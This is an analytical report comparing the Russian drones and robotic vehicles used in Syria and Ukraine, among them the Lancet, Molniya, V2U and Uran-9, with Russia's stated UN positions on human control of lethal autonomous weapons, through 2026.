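# Russian autonomous weapons in Syria and Ukraine, compared with Russia's stated position on human control

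## The weapons, and what it means for a person to control them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks a target without further action by a person. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Delegates call them lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), a term that still has no agreed definition. Russia takes part in the talks, and its diplomats hold that people remain responsible for lethal force and that each state may choose how it exercises control over its weapons.

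Over the same years, Russian forces in Syria and Ukraine have used weapons that rely increasingly on onboard computers. Operators cannot control some of the recent ones after launch. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that V2U attack drones that came down in Ukraine in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of communication. In the summer of 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, described a Molniya drone with a camera and a computer but no control antenna. He warned that Russia was now launching such drones in large numbers, according to *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026). Three days after his warning, one of them killed three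 people in the city of Zaporizhzhia, according to Ukrainian officers and investigators cited in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026).

If those descriptions are right, whoever launched the drones could neither see what the drones were about to hit nor stop them. Whether that contradicts the Russian position depends on what "control" requires. A person can control a weapon by steering it, by picking its target and leaving it to attack on its own, or by deciding in advance what kinds of targets it may attack.

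### The six weapons

The Uran-9 is a tracked ground vehicle armed with an automatic cannon and anti-tank missiles. An operator in a separate vehicle drives it and fires its weapons by radio. The Russian company 766 UPTK developed it. Russian officials confirmed in 2018 that the army had tried it in Syria.

The KUB and the Lancet are loitering munitions, drones that carry a warhead and can circle over an area before they dive on a target and destroy themselves. ZALA Aero, which is tied to the Kalashnikov arms group, makes both. The KUB flies for about 30 minutes, and its crew either enters coordinates or loads an image of the target. Russian state news agencies reported in December 2021 that it had struck militants in the Syrian province of Idlib, and photographs of unexploded KUBs in Kyiv circulated in March 2022, as Bode and Watts recount in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023).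 The Lancet sends video back to its operator. Russian forces used it rarely in the first months of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and in large numbers only from October 2022.

The Molniya is a small fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood. Volunteers designed it in garage workshops, and the state then paid for mass production under a company called Sudoplatov. Bondar dates the first reports of its use to May 2024. The ordinary version launches from a catapult and an operator guides it to the target, according to HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, as cited in ArmyInform's *Enemy adapted the “Molniya” drone for Aerial Reconnaissance* (2025).

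The V2U is also a catapult-launched loitering munition, with a 2.9 kg warhead, and nobody outside Russia seems to know who makes it. HUR first noticed it in photographs from a military open day in Kazan in September 2024. Its first known combat use was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

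The Geran is the Russian version of the Iranian Shahed, a long-range drone that Russia has launched at Ukraine since September 2022 and now builds itself. It flies to satellite coordinates that its crew loads before launch. Bode and Watts do not count it as a loitering munition because it does not loiter. But *From Shahed to Geran* (Bondar and Errera, 2026) describes it as a base design that Russia repeatedly modifies. The recent additions listed in *War&Sanctions* (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine [HUR], 2026) include a sensor that homes in on the emissions of air-defence radars.

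In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Beskrestnov says that elements of artificial intelligence appeared first in the Lancet, then in the V2U, then in the Molniya, and that he expects the Shahed type to follow. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that several kinds of Russian strike weapon also use the small Nvidia computer at the centre of the V2U.

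| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November 2017 | The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body on LAWS, holds its first meeting |
| 2018 | Russian officials confirm trials of the Uran-9 in Syria |
| 2019 | ZALA Aero presents the KUB in February and the Lancet in June |
| December 2021 | Russian state agencies report KUB strikes in Syria |
| March 2022 | KUBs appear in Kyiv |
| September–October 2022 | Russia begins Geran attacks and starts to use the Lancet in large numbers |
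| Mid to late 2023 | Lancets with automatic lock-on reach the front |
| May 2024 | First reports of the Molniya in combat |
| February 2025 | First known combat use of the V2U |
| October–November 2025 | Ukraine recovers V2Us without a modem |
| July 2026 | Beskrestnov reports Molniyas without a control antenna; the attack of 6 July kills three people in Zaporizhzhia |
| August 2026 | HUR reports an Nvidia computer in the S-71 cruise missile |

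### Remote control, lock-on and target selection by software

A remotely controlled small attack drone sends video from a camera in its nose to the operator's screen over a control link (radio, the mobile phone network or a cable). The operator's commands travel back over the link and move the drone's control surfaces. The operator finds the target, judges what it is and steers the drone into it, while the electronics on board do little more than keep the aircraft stable. The attack usually fails if the link is lost.

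Lock-on puts a computer between the camera and the autopilot. The operator still finds the target and marks it on the screen, in effect by drawing a box around it. The computer stores the part of the image inside the box. In the next frame it looks for the best match to that image, measures how far the match lies from the point the drone is heading for, and sends the autopilot a correction. It repeats this many times a second until impact, so the drone can follow a moving vehicle with no further help from the operator. The Institute for the Study of War, in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), dates the first Russian use of this technique to the Lancet-3 in mid to late 2023. Beskrestnov says in Kohanets's *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* that ordinary Molniyas have it too.

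A tracker of this sort does not need to identify what it follows. Bondar describes the Molniya's tracker as using contrast and motion, without classifying objects as tanks or trucks. The person who drew the box therefore judges whether the object inside it is a legitimate target, and is responsible for any mistake in that judgement.

When software selects the target, a separate program draws the box. Engineers first train a neural network on thousands of labelled images until it can pick out categories such as "military truck" or "person". In flight, the network processes each frame and returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a score for how well the object fits that label. The program discards boxes with low scores or with labels that are not on the list its planners loaded, then picks one of the rest by a fixed rule, such as the highest score. That box goes to the same kind of tracker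 that a lock-on drone uses. From then on the two flights look alike from the outside, which is one reason video of a dive is weak evidence of whether a person or software picked the target.

The planners' list is also imprecise. Bode and Watts point out that a target profile can only be a technical approximation of what the user means to hit. A network trained to recognize trucks will detect them regardless of who owns them.

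Navigation is separate from target selection, though reports on these drones often conflate the two. A drone with no usable satellite signal can work out its position by matching the ground below to stored images with known coordinates. American Tomahawk cruise missiles did this in the 1980s. A drone can use this method to reach a building that a person picked the day before, without choosing a target itself.

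The hardware has become smaller and cheaper. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, AIN's investigation with Ukraine's Molfar Intelligence Institute into Russian autonomous long-range weapons, describes the unit in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile as weighing about 20 kg, with a processor from the era of the first desktop PCs. A computer the size of a credit card now does the same work, and Russia fits one in the Molniya and in newer Gerans. Similar hardware is enough for lock-on, but to detect and classify targets a drone needs something more powerful, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars. A Jetson found in a wreck is therefore good evidence that the drone could have selected targets, though only the program stored on it can establish whether it did.

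### Why jamming moves these functions on board

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a drone's receiver uses. Once the noise at the drone's antenna is strong enough, the operator's commands no longer get through. The defender has an advantage because the operator may be 30 km away while the jammer is next to the target. As the drone descends, hills and buildings also begin to block the operator's signal. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) quotes Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served for six months in a Ukrainian drone team, calling standard piloted drones "highly susceptible to electronic-warfare jamming".

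Lock-on helps only in the last stretch of the flight, so it does not solve the problem of a link that fails earlier, which Ukrainian manufacturers have encountered. One told the Institute for the Study of War's sources in 2024 that Russia placed its jammers along the front line, so that drones lost contact soon after launch. Another said in May 2025 that the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise a target from 500 metres. The operator therefore has to hold the link past the jammers and almost all the way to the target before the drone can lock on. A drone that navigates by sight and selects its own target avoids this problem because it operates without a link.

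AIN adds a motive unrelated to jammers at the target. Without a satellite network like Starlink or a chain of relay stations, an attacker can strike deep behind the front only at coordinates known in advance, which limits it to fixed objects. Software that selects targets would let the same drone hunt for moving ones. AIN also argues that a 25% error rate would hardly matter to an attacker with enough cheap drones. That seems right in military terms, but it doesn't account for the people who could be hit by mistake.

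Jamming does not force an army to drop the operator. A drone on a fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, and a person flies it until impact. Russian developers turned to such drones in 2024, while machine vision was still unreliable. *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) treats cable and autonomy as two ways to defeat jamming, the defender's cheapest protection. The cable adds weight and reduces payload and range. Jamming explains why a military would want a drone without a radio link, but a military that builds one without any link has also decided that extra range matters more than keeping an operator.

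### The decision chain and time beyond recall

Arms-control debates usually sort weapons by whether a person is in, on or out of "the loop". Bode and Watts, building on work by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, describe five levels of human control, from a person who deliberates over each target before an attack to a system that selects targets from pre-programmed profiles and attacks by itself. These labels are useful, but a single label doesn't describe a weapon well if control changes during its flight. For example, a Molniya operator is in the loop at launch but may be out of it half a minute before impact.

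It is more useful to break the attack into a decision chain of five questions. Who sets the area? Who sets the kind of target? Who picks the particular target? Who picks the moment of attack? And who can still call it off? For the basic types of flight the answers are these:

| | Remote control | Lock-on, then the link fails | Software selection, no link | Coordinates loaded before launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
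| Area | Operator | Operator | Planner | Planner |
| Kind of target | Operator | Operator | Planner, within what engineers trained the software to recognise | Planner |
| Particular target | Operator | Operator | Software | Planner |
| Moment of attack | Operator | Operator, by locking on | Software | Planner, by timing the launch |
| Calling it off | Operator, while the link holds | Nobody, once the link fails | Nobody, after launch | Nobody, after launch |

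Only the weapons in the software-selection column are autonomous in the sense used here. An operator cannot stop a Geran flying to fixed coordinates either, but a person chose the building it hits. A drone could also select its own target and still have a working link through which an operator could veto the strike. Early V2Us had a mobile-network modem, so whether an operator could veto their strikes remains an open question, unlike for later V2Us.

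In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov describes telling a drone to fly in a certain direction and look for the first warehouse. The planner still sets the kind of target and, loosely, the area, but no person has considered which warehouse the drone will find or who is inside it that day.

The last row of the table also needs a number, the time beyond recall, which is how long a weapon flies or drives with no person able to stop it. If the operator of a drone flying at 100 km/h locks on to a target 1 km away and the link fails at that instant, the drone is beyond recall for 36 seconds. If the same drone is launched without a link at a target 40 km away, it is beyond recall for 24 minutes.

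A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 500 metres in 36 seconds and 20 km in 24 minutes. In 24 minutes, a petrol station that was empty at launch can also fill with customers and empty again several times. The 36 seconds are a worst case, because an operator whose link survives can still break off the attack, and that operator has at least seen the target. For the drone without a link, the 24 minutes are certain from launch, and nobody on the launching side sees the target during the flight.

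### Who produces the evidence

Almost everyone who describes these weapons has an interest in how they are seen. ZALA Aero and Kalashnikov sell drones, and a drone that sounds precise and intelligent is easier to sell. English-language reports have credited the KUB with artificial intelligence that recognises targets. Bode and Watts traced the claim to a Kalashnikov fact sheet about a technology ZALA was developing, which does not mention the KUB. Strike videos are selective too, because the makers and the Russian defence ministry decide which ones to release.

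Ukraine has the wreckage of these weapons, and HUR publishes its examinations on War&Sanctions, a portal that two other Ukrainian state bodies set up in 2022 to expose those who help Russia's war effort, knowingly or not, according to Vincent (2025), in *AI-enabled Russian loitering munition built on NVIDIA, Sony & Intel components*. There is reason to read HUR's findings carefully, because reports of Western parts and frightening new weapons help Ukraine argue for tighter sanctions and more aid. But the parts themselves are fairly easy to check. Nvidia, which does not want its products in Russian drones, confirmed from photographs by *The New York Times* that modules from Zaporizhzhia were Jetson Orins. HUR is also sometimes cautious, and wrote only that the same module in the S-71 missile "may indicate" artificial intelligence. It is much harder for outsiders to verify what the software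 does, because the public account of the code comes from the Ukrainian officials and experts who examined it.

Much of the evidence also comes from one man, Beskrestnov, who is the source, or one of the main sources, for Levytska, NV, Gwara Media, Kohanets and much of Long War Journal's account of the V2U. The Russian outlet Lenta.ru's *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* (2026) reported in July that a Molniya had attacked a target without a pilot, but it took the story from Beskrestnov's Telegram channel, so it is not independent confirmation from the Russian side.

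Outside analysts can only partly work around this. Bondar drew on official Russian documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, and had foreign specialists check her technical interpretation. Yet her chapter on the V2U links to Long War Journal, which relies on HUR and Beskrestnov, and Kramer quotes Bondar on the importance of the Zaporizhzhia attack. Bode and Watts concluded in 2023 that gaps in the open data fundamentally limit what anyone can know about the quality of human control over loitering munitions. More information has come out since, mostly from Ukraine, but a dozen articles on one drone may still rely on the same few people who have physically examined it.

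## What Russia has told the United Nations and its own forces

Russian diplomats have been setting out their country's official position in writing since 2017, mostly in working papers for the GGE and submissions to the UN Secretary-General. They repeat whole paragraphs from one year to the next, so a change of wording is easy to notice.

Russia's first detailed text is *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), from April of that year. Russia followed it with a March 2019 paper on the military uses of LAWS and with *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021). In March 2024 it gave the GGE another working paper, which Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) lists as *Approaches of the Russian Federation to the issue of emerging technologies*. Russia also made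 two submissions to the Secretary-General, one in 2024 on LAWS and one in 2025 on military AI in general, which is also the subject of its June 2026 working paper.

Gerald Mako's *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026) summarises Russia's position as holding that people must remain accountable for lethal force and that each state decides for itself how to ensure this. Mako counts the March 2024 paper among the foundations of that position.

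### The person who gives the order

In 2018 Russia placed responsibility for the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems on "the relevant officer". Since 2021 it has been more specific, placing responsibility on the official who gives the weapon its task and orders its use. Russia says states, developers and manufacturers are responsible for their own decisions to create and use the technology.

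On this account, a Russian official who orders a V2U into an area is responsible for whatever it hits, even if software picked the target. The official can't blame the machine, but the rule doesn't prohibit any weapon. A commander is just as responsible for a minefield that nobody can switch off, so a drone that nobody can call back also satisfies the rule.

In both submissions Russia wrote that the official "should have adequate knowledge and skills" about how the weapon works, and should decide whether to use it and plan its use. An officer who has no idea how often a drone's software mistakes a delivery van for an army truck can hardly meet that standard. In 2025 Russia added that control rests on all the information available at the moment of the decision to use force. It did not ask the official to look again later. If a drone flies for 24 minutes without a link, the official's information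 about the target area is at least 24 minutes old when the drone arrives.

Russia also does not insist that a person pick the particular target. In the 2018 paper it objected to defining LAWS by "aim identification and hit command", meaning the choice of a target and the order to strike it. Russia argued that machines would do both better under certain conditions, and that such a definition would signal a wish to reserve these functions for people. It called that "hardly a promising approach", arguing that a person has already set the functions through an algorithm. In the same paragraph Russia said it did not doubt the need for human control. Russia can therefore regard a weapon as under human control even if a planner sets only the area and the kind of target, and software picks the particular target and the moment of attack.

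### No outside standard

From 2018 to 2026 Russia has held that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control. It rejects "meaningful human control", a phrase that a number of other governments want as a common standard. In 2018 it objected because it doubted that anyone could devise criteria for how much control is enough. Since 2021 it has mostly argued that the phrase has no general relation to law and politicises the discussion.

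The practical objection has some merit, because "meaningful" is not self-explanatory and the GGE has not settled what it means in meetings since 2017. But Russia proposes no threshold to replace the one it rejects. In 2025 it also added predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability to the concepts it objects to. Yet a few lines earlier it had listed "increased reliability and fault tolerance" first among the means of exercising control, and in 2021 it had favoured limits on LAWS because such limits could make the weapons more predictable. The most likely explanation is that Russia accepts reliability as a goal for its own engineers but objects to it as a test that foreigners might apply to Russian weapons.

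Russia holds that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies fully to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and does not need to be adapted. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use. In its 2019 paper, Russia described a nationwide system that reviews weapons under Article 36 at every stage of development and again while they are in service.

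If Russia's weapons review system works as Russia described it, Russia has reviewed the V2U and the version of the Molniya without a control antenna. Russia correctly noted in its 2024 submission that Article 36 does not prescribe how a state conducts a review or require it to publish the findings, so outsiders have no right to see the results. Russia opposes a universal mechanism for such reviews and offers a voluntary exchange of best practices, subject to national security and trade secrets.

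It is harder to establish what Russia has told its own forces. In the 2025 submission, Russia reported that military orders and training programmes for all categories of personnel cover humanitarian law, including the law on new weapons. It also reported that in 2022 it adopted a *Concept of Activities of the Armed Forces* for developing and using weapons with AI. The submission gives the concept's title and year but none of its provisions. Mako describes it as internal guidelines on human accountability but doesn't quote it either. It therefore remains unclear whether the concept requires an operator to be able to stop an attack.

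### Obligations and options

Russia names many ways to keep a weapon under control and uses different verbs for them. The English versions are unofficial translations, so their wording is worth checking against the Russian original of the 2025 submission, *Документ Российской Федерации во исполнение резолюции ГА ООН 79/239*.

| Measure | Verb in Russian and English | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A way for an operator or an "upper-level control system" to intervene, up to complete deactivation | *должна быть*, "should" | Obligation |
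| An official with adequate knowledge who decides on the weapon's use and plans it | *должно*, "should" | Obligation |
| Risk assessment during design, development, testing and deployment | *должны быть*, "should" | Obligation |
| Greater reliability and fault tolerance | *может*, "can" | Option |
| Limits on types of target | *может*, "can" | Option |
| Limits on duration, area and scale of use | *может*, "can" | Option |
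| Timely intervention and deactivation | *может*, "can" | Option |
| Testing in realistic operating conditions | *может*, "can" | Option |
| Admitting only people who have mastered the procedures | *может*, "can" | Option |
| Checks on production, sorting and disposal | *может*, "can" | Option |
| Continuous monitoring by an operator who can end the mission in an emergency | *могла бы*, "could" | Option |

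These are position papers, not law, and "obligation" here means only a measure that Russia presented as something a weapon, an official or a development programme ought to have.

The Russian wording partly explains why factory inspections and disposal count as human control over a weapon. *Контроль* usually means checking or supervision, while *управление* means steering or command, and the translators render both as "control". In the English version, Russia argues that human control need not be "direct control", but the Russian is closer to "supervision need not consist solely of steering". That claim is fairly modest, since few people would argue that a commander must steer a missile in order to supervise its use.

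Intervention appears in the table twice, once as an obligation and once as an option. The two entries are consistent if engineers must build the weapon so that a person can intervene, but officers may rely on something else on a given mission, such as a limit on the types of target. On this reading, a drone with no receiver does not meet the obligation, because nobody could intervene on any mission.

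Russia's sentence on intervention uses "should", and the Russian original has the same verb where it says that the forms of control should remain at each state's discretion (*должны оставаться на усмотрение государств*). Russia can't easily treat that sentence as firm and the one on intervention as a suggestion. A Russian diplomat might prefer to read intervention as one option among several, so that a state that has limited the targets and the flight time has done enough, but then the sentence on intervention would add nothing.

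Russia requires that either a human or an "upper-level control system" be able to intervene, so a weapon might comply even if no human could. The phrase could mean a command post, either staffed or automated. At a stretch, it could mean a supervisory program on board the drone, in which case a V2U could comply without any link. Russia does not make this argument in either submission.

Russia included the requirement in 2019, 2024 and 2025 but left it out in 2018 and 2021. The June 2026 paper also omits it, listing intervention and deactivation only "among possible methods" of maintaining control. This omission is weak evidence that the policy changed, because the paper opens by referring readers to Russia's 2025 submission for its principled approaches. Russia may still have retreated from the requirement, since by then Ukraine had recovered V2Us without a modem.

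### A definition that leaves out munitions

Since 2019 Russia has proposed defining lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) as fully autonomous "unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carry out combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". The exception for ordnance and the condition that no operator be involved can each exclude weapons already in use.

"Ordnance" translates *боеприпасы* (munitions), and the Russian term for a loitering munition, *барражирующий боеприпас*, contains the same word. Read literally, the definition therefore excludes the KUB, the Lancet and the V2U, regardless of what their software does. A person also prepares every V2U for its mission and launches it, and Russia leaves open whether that counts as operator involvement. If it does, hardly any weapon could meet the definition.

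In 2018 and 2019 Russia went further and opposed any discussion of drones as LAWS, because it considered them a type of highly automated system. That position would also exclude the Molniya and the Geran from the discussion. The 2021 considerations and the 2024 submission no longer mention drones, but Russia kept the broader principle that *existing* highly automated systems should not form a special category in need of immediate restrictions. This principle benefits a state that is fielding new weapons, because each one becomes an existing system once it is in service.

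In the 2018 paper Russia quoted its defence ministry's working definition of an "autonomous weapons system", which covers only equipment "that is not a munition" and so excludes the V2U. The paper also lists things the ministry's definitions do not cover, and this list could support a narrower reading of the exception for munitions. It includes unguided munitions, munitions that a person guides (by laser or wire, for example), mines and unexploded ordnance, but not munitions that find their own targets. The definition of an autonomous weapons system also includes equipment under remote control, so it covers the Uran-9, which an operator drives and fires by radio, but not a V2U that selects its own target.

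Russia has avoided defining lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) by their functions. It wrote in 2018 that if LAWS were defined as anything that identifies a target and gives the command to hit it, the category would have to include highly automated systems that were already available. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has not settled the question. Its draft text, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), leaves room for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

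Despite Russia's narrow definition of LAWS, its own requirement on intervention now covers weapons such as the V2U. In 2024 the requirement applied to LAWS, so a diplomat could have argued that the V2U is a munition and therefore not covered. In its 2025 submission, Russia applied the same sentence to all "weapons systems and military equipment with AI technologies", with no exception for munitions or drones. On 27 October 2025 a Russian foreign ministry official, Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, told a General Assembly committee that this submission reflected Russia's position in detail. V2Us without a modem were coming down in Ukraine that autumn.

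### Whether such weapons exist

For a time, Russia's main argument against new rules was that no working autonomous weapons existed to regulate. In a statement of 10 November 2017, quoted in Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations*, it called "the lack of working samples of such weapons systems" the main problem in the discussion. In April 2018 it complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality", again arguing that no lethal autonomous weapons systems were in operation. Paul Scharre, an American analyst of autonomous weapons, told Defense One that Russian companies seemed to be racing to develop the weapons whose existence Russian diplomats disputed.

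Given Russia's admission about functions, its claim that LAWS did not exist depended partly on how it defined them. Russia had in mind systems that could identify a target and command a hit, but it did not call them LAWS. Someone using the functional definition could accept every fact in the 2018 paper and still conclude that autonomous weapons existed.

Russia gradually stopped saying that LAWS do not exist. In March 2019 it wrote of "potential LAWS" and their possible uses, such as destroying military facilities and guarding nuclear power plants. In 2021 it discussed the duties of officials "when using LAWS" and did not repeat the claim that there were none. In 2024 it said it was "common knowledge" that LAWS can be more effective than a human operator and make fewer errors, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim. That claim is also absent from the 2025 submission and the June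 2026 paper. In these texts, Russia neither retracts it nor acknowledges having such a weapon. It now relies instead on the argument that existing law is enough.

### Votes against the General Assembly resolutions

Russia voted against the General Assembly's resolutions on LAWS in both 2023 and 2024. In its explanation of vote on 6 November 2024, it listed ten paragraphs it had opposed individually (Russian Federation, 2024). It abstained on the others put to a separate vote.

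Most of Russia's objections concerned the forum. It accused the sponsors of opening a parallel track in New York that would undermine the GGE, and it saw no added value in the informal consultations that the 2024 text proposed. It also complained that the draft switched between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems", which could make it harder for the GGE to agree on a definition. On substance, Russia argued that the text dwelt on the dangers of LAWS, neglected their advantages, and gave too much weight to ethics and human rights. It also opposed bans and deadlines that it considered artificial.

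Russia's choice of forum is hard to separate from its position on the substance. The GGE in Geneva decides by consensus, so Russia can block any decision there, while in the General Assembly it can only vote no and be outvoted. In a working paper of November 2024, Russia asked for the Geneva talks to continue on a "discussion mandate", which would allow talks but not treaty negotiations. Russia still took part in the General Assembly process it opposed. Its 2024 submission, with its full list of means of control, was a contribution to a report that the 2023 resolution had requested.

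### The review conference of November 2026

The GGE's mandate ran until 2026, and the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide what would follow. On the first day Russia blocked adoption of the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). On the last scheduled day its delegates repeatedly objected and proposed minor amendments. About 100 states supported legally binding rules, and Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

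*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the final night. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, and some of his account is second-hand because much of what he describes happened behind closed doors. He writes that a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. The majority weakened its proposal in stages, from a protocol to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

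At about two in the morning, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold also holds the United States responsible, and Russia could not have been so effective without the consensus rule. But the objections he attributes to Russia match what it had been writing for years, which makes his account more credible on this point.

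The conference ended with an agreement to write an instrument whose legal force is still undecided. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 member states will keep talking until 2028. Russia conceded a little by joining the consensus, since in 2021 it had considered even talks on non-binding rules of conduct premature. It also kept what it had asked for in June, which was further work in a body that cannot adopt a standard of human control without Russia's consent.

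## The Uran-9 trials in Syria

In April 2018, the month of Russia's first detailed UN paper on LAWS, a researcher from the Russian defence ministry told a conference in St Petersburg that soldiers testing the remotely operated Uran-9 in Syria had repeatedly lost control of it.

### The vehicle and its crew

The Uran-9 looks like a small tank. It weighs 12 tonnes, is 5 metres long and can reach about 35 km/h on roads and 24 km/h off-road, according to Kohanets's *From Hype to Humiliation*. It has a 30 mm automatic cannon with a machine gun beside it. Overt Defense's *Russia’s Killer UGV “Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks”* adds that it carries either four Ataka anti-tank missiles or up to a dozen thermobaric rockets, which kill by blast and heat.

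The Uran-9 carries no crew. A full set consists of four combat vehicles and a command post on a KamAZ truck, according to MilitaryLeak's *Russian Armed Forces to Receive 20 Uran-9 Unmanned Combat Ground Vehicle* (2021). The operators steer, aim and fire by live video, as drone operators do. Video needs far more radio capacity than commands do, and it has to arrive without interruption. If the picture freezes, the operators can't see where they are driving the vehicle and should not fire its weapons.

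According to *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018), the designers intended a single Uran-9 to work up to 3 km from its operator, and a team of them up to 6 km. Such a vehicle is useful largely because this distance keeps the crew away from the fighting.

The Uran-9 may also have been able to move without an operator. Lifeboat's *Russia Deploys Its Uran-9 Combat Robots in Syria* (2019) describes a mode in which it follows a predefined road autonomously, though this mode covers only navigation.

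### What Anisimov reported

The researcher was Andrei Anisimov of the ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* reports that he spoke at a conference on "Actual Problems of Protection and Security", held at the Kuznetsov Naval Academy from 3 to 6 April 2018. Many later English accounts rely on Defence Blog. *Advanced military technology in Russia* (Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues, 2021) cites a post of 16 June 2018 on the Russian military blog BMPD. Another blog, btvtinfo (2019), has a rough English translation of a page from the report itself. The translation agrees with Defence Blog on every number that both give, and lists several faults in the Uran-9 that Defence Blog left out.

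The operators could keep steady control of the Uran-9 over an average of 300 to 500 metres among low buildings, between a tenth and a sixth of the intended 3 km. btvtinfo gives this as the distance from a "forward control point", which suggests that at least some of the crew worked close behind the vehicle. The operators lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.

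Those losses add up to at most 17 minutes of short interruptions and three hours of long ones. The published figures don't include the total hours of operation, so there is no way to calculate how often control failed. Nineteen losses might be tolerable for a prototype over six months, but not over two days.

Even with a working link, the operators saw poorly and could identify targets at no more than 2 km. The firing operators had monochrome, low-resolution screens, and the thermal sight failed twice. One optical station, meant to spot enemy sights and observation devices, missed them and produced false signals. The weapons and sights had no stabilisation, so the vehicle could fire only when stationary. Bendett noticed signs of this in an earlier test video, in which the Uran-9 fired its machine gun on the move but its cannon only at a halt, and in an open field.

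The missile launch circuits failed eight times. The rollers and suspension springs were unreliable, and the vehicle often needed repairs in the field. The cannon failed outright once and had six "delays", the term used in the English versions.

That word is probably a literal translation of *задержка*, the Russian gunnery term for a stoppage, a mechanical fault in which the gun jams and somebody has to clear it. A delay between the operator's command and the shot would be more worrying, because a person could step into the line of fire in the meantime. StrategyPage's *Syrian Reality Defeats Russian Robotank* (2019) describes commands that took up to a minute to work or had no effect, but it gives no source. Some of the reports of slow commands may have come from a mistranslated report of the gun jamming.

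Anisimov worked for the ministry that was buying the vehicle, which makes his account more credible than most claims about Russian weapons. A customer has some reason to complain loudly, and Bendett qualifies the account with "if true" and suggests that the talk may reflect the ministry's attitude to its manufacturers. But an official with a general grievance would have little need to invent eight faults in a missile circuit. A larger gap in the account is why control was lost, since buildings, hostile jamming, other Russian transmitters and bad equipment could all produce the same figures.

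### Conflicting dates and distances

Accounts disagree about when the trials took place. StrategyPage says that Russia sent two Uran-9s to Syria in 2016. But on 9 January 2017, in Sputnik's *Russia Mulls Sending Uran-9 Combat Robots to Syria* (2017), a Russian defence commentator was still discussing whether Russia might use the vehicle there. Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran-9 unmanned ground vehicle in Syria* (2018) gives May 2017, and Lifeboat, citing official sources, gives 2018.

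The trials must have taken place before Anisimov described them in early April 2018, and the Sputnik item makes a date before January 2017 unlikely. May 2017 is possible, but so are most other months in that period. The 2018 date may be when the public learned of the trials, since The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* says that the Russian military disclosed the test in May of that year.

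Army Recognition also reports a control range of "33 to 54 meters" around high-rise buildings, whereas Anisimov gave 300 to 500 metres around low-rise ones. His figures equal 328 and 547 yards, so somebody probably converted them, dropped a digit and labelled the result as metres. Sources differ less on the intended range, from 2.8 km in StrategyPage to 4 km in Bendett and colleagues. On either figure, the operators in Syria had to stay several times closer to the vehicle than the designers had planned.

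### What the vehicle did without its operators

No source establishes what the Uran-9 did during the two long losses of control. Keller (2018), in *Russia’s Much-Hyped Robot Tank Is Actually Steaming Hot Garbage*, finds it unclear what "loss of control" means and infers that the vehicle simply stopped working.

He is probably right. At its off-road speed, a Uran-9 that kept driving for an hour and a half could have covered 36 km. If a 12-tonne armed vehicle had driven that far uncontrolled, Anisimov would presumably have put it near the top of his list. Control was also lost for so long that a broken component is at least as likely a cause as a weak signal. If a building had blocked the radio, the crew could have moved closer and restored control within minutes, unless enemy fire made that impossible.

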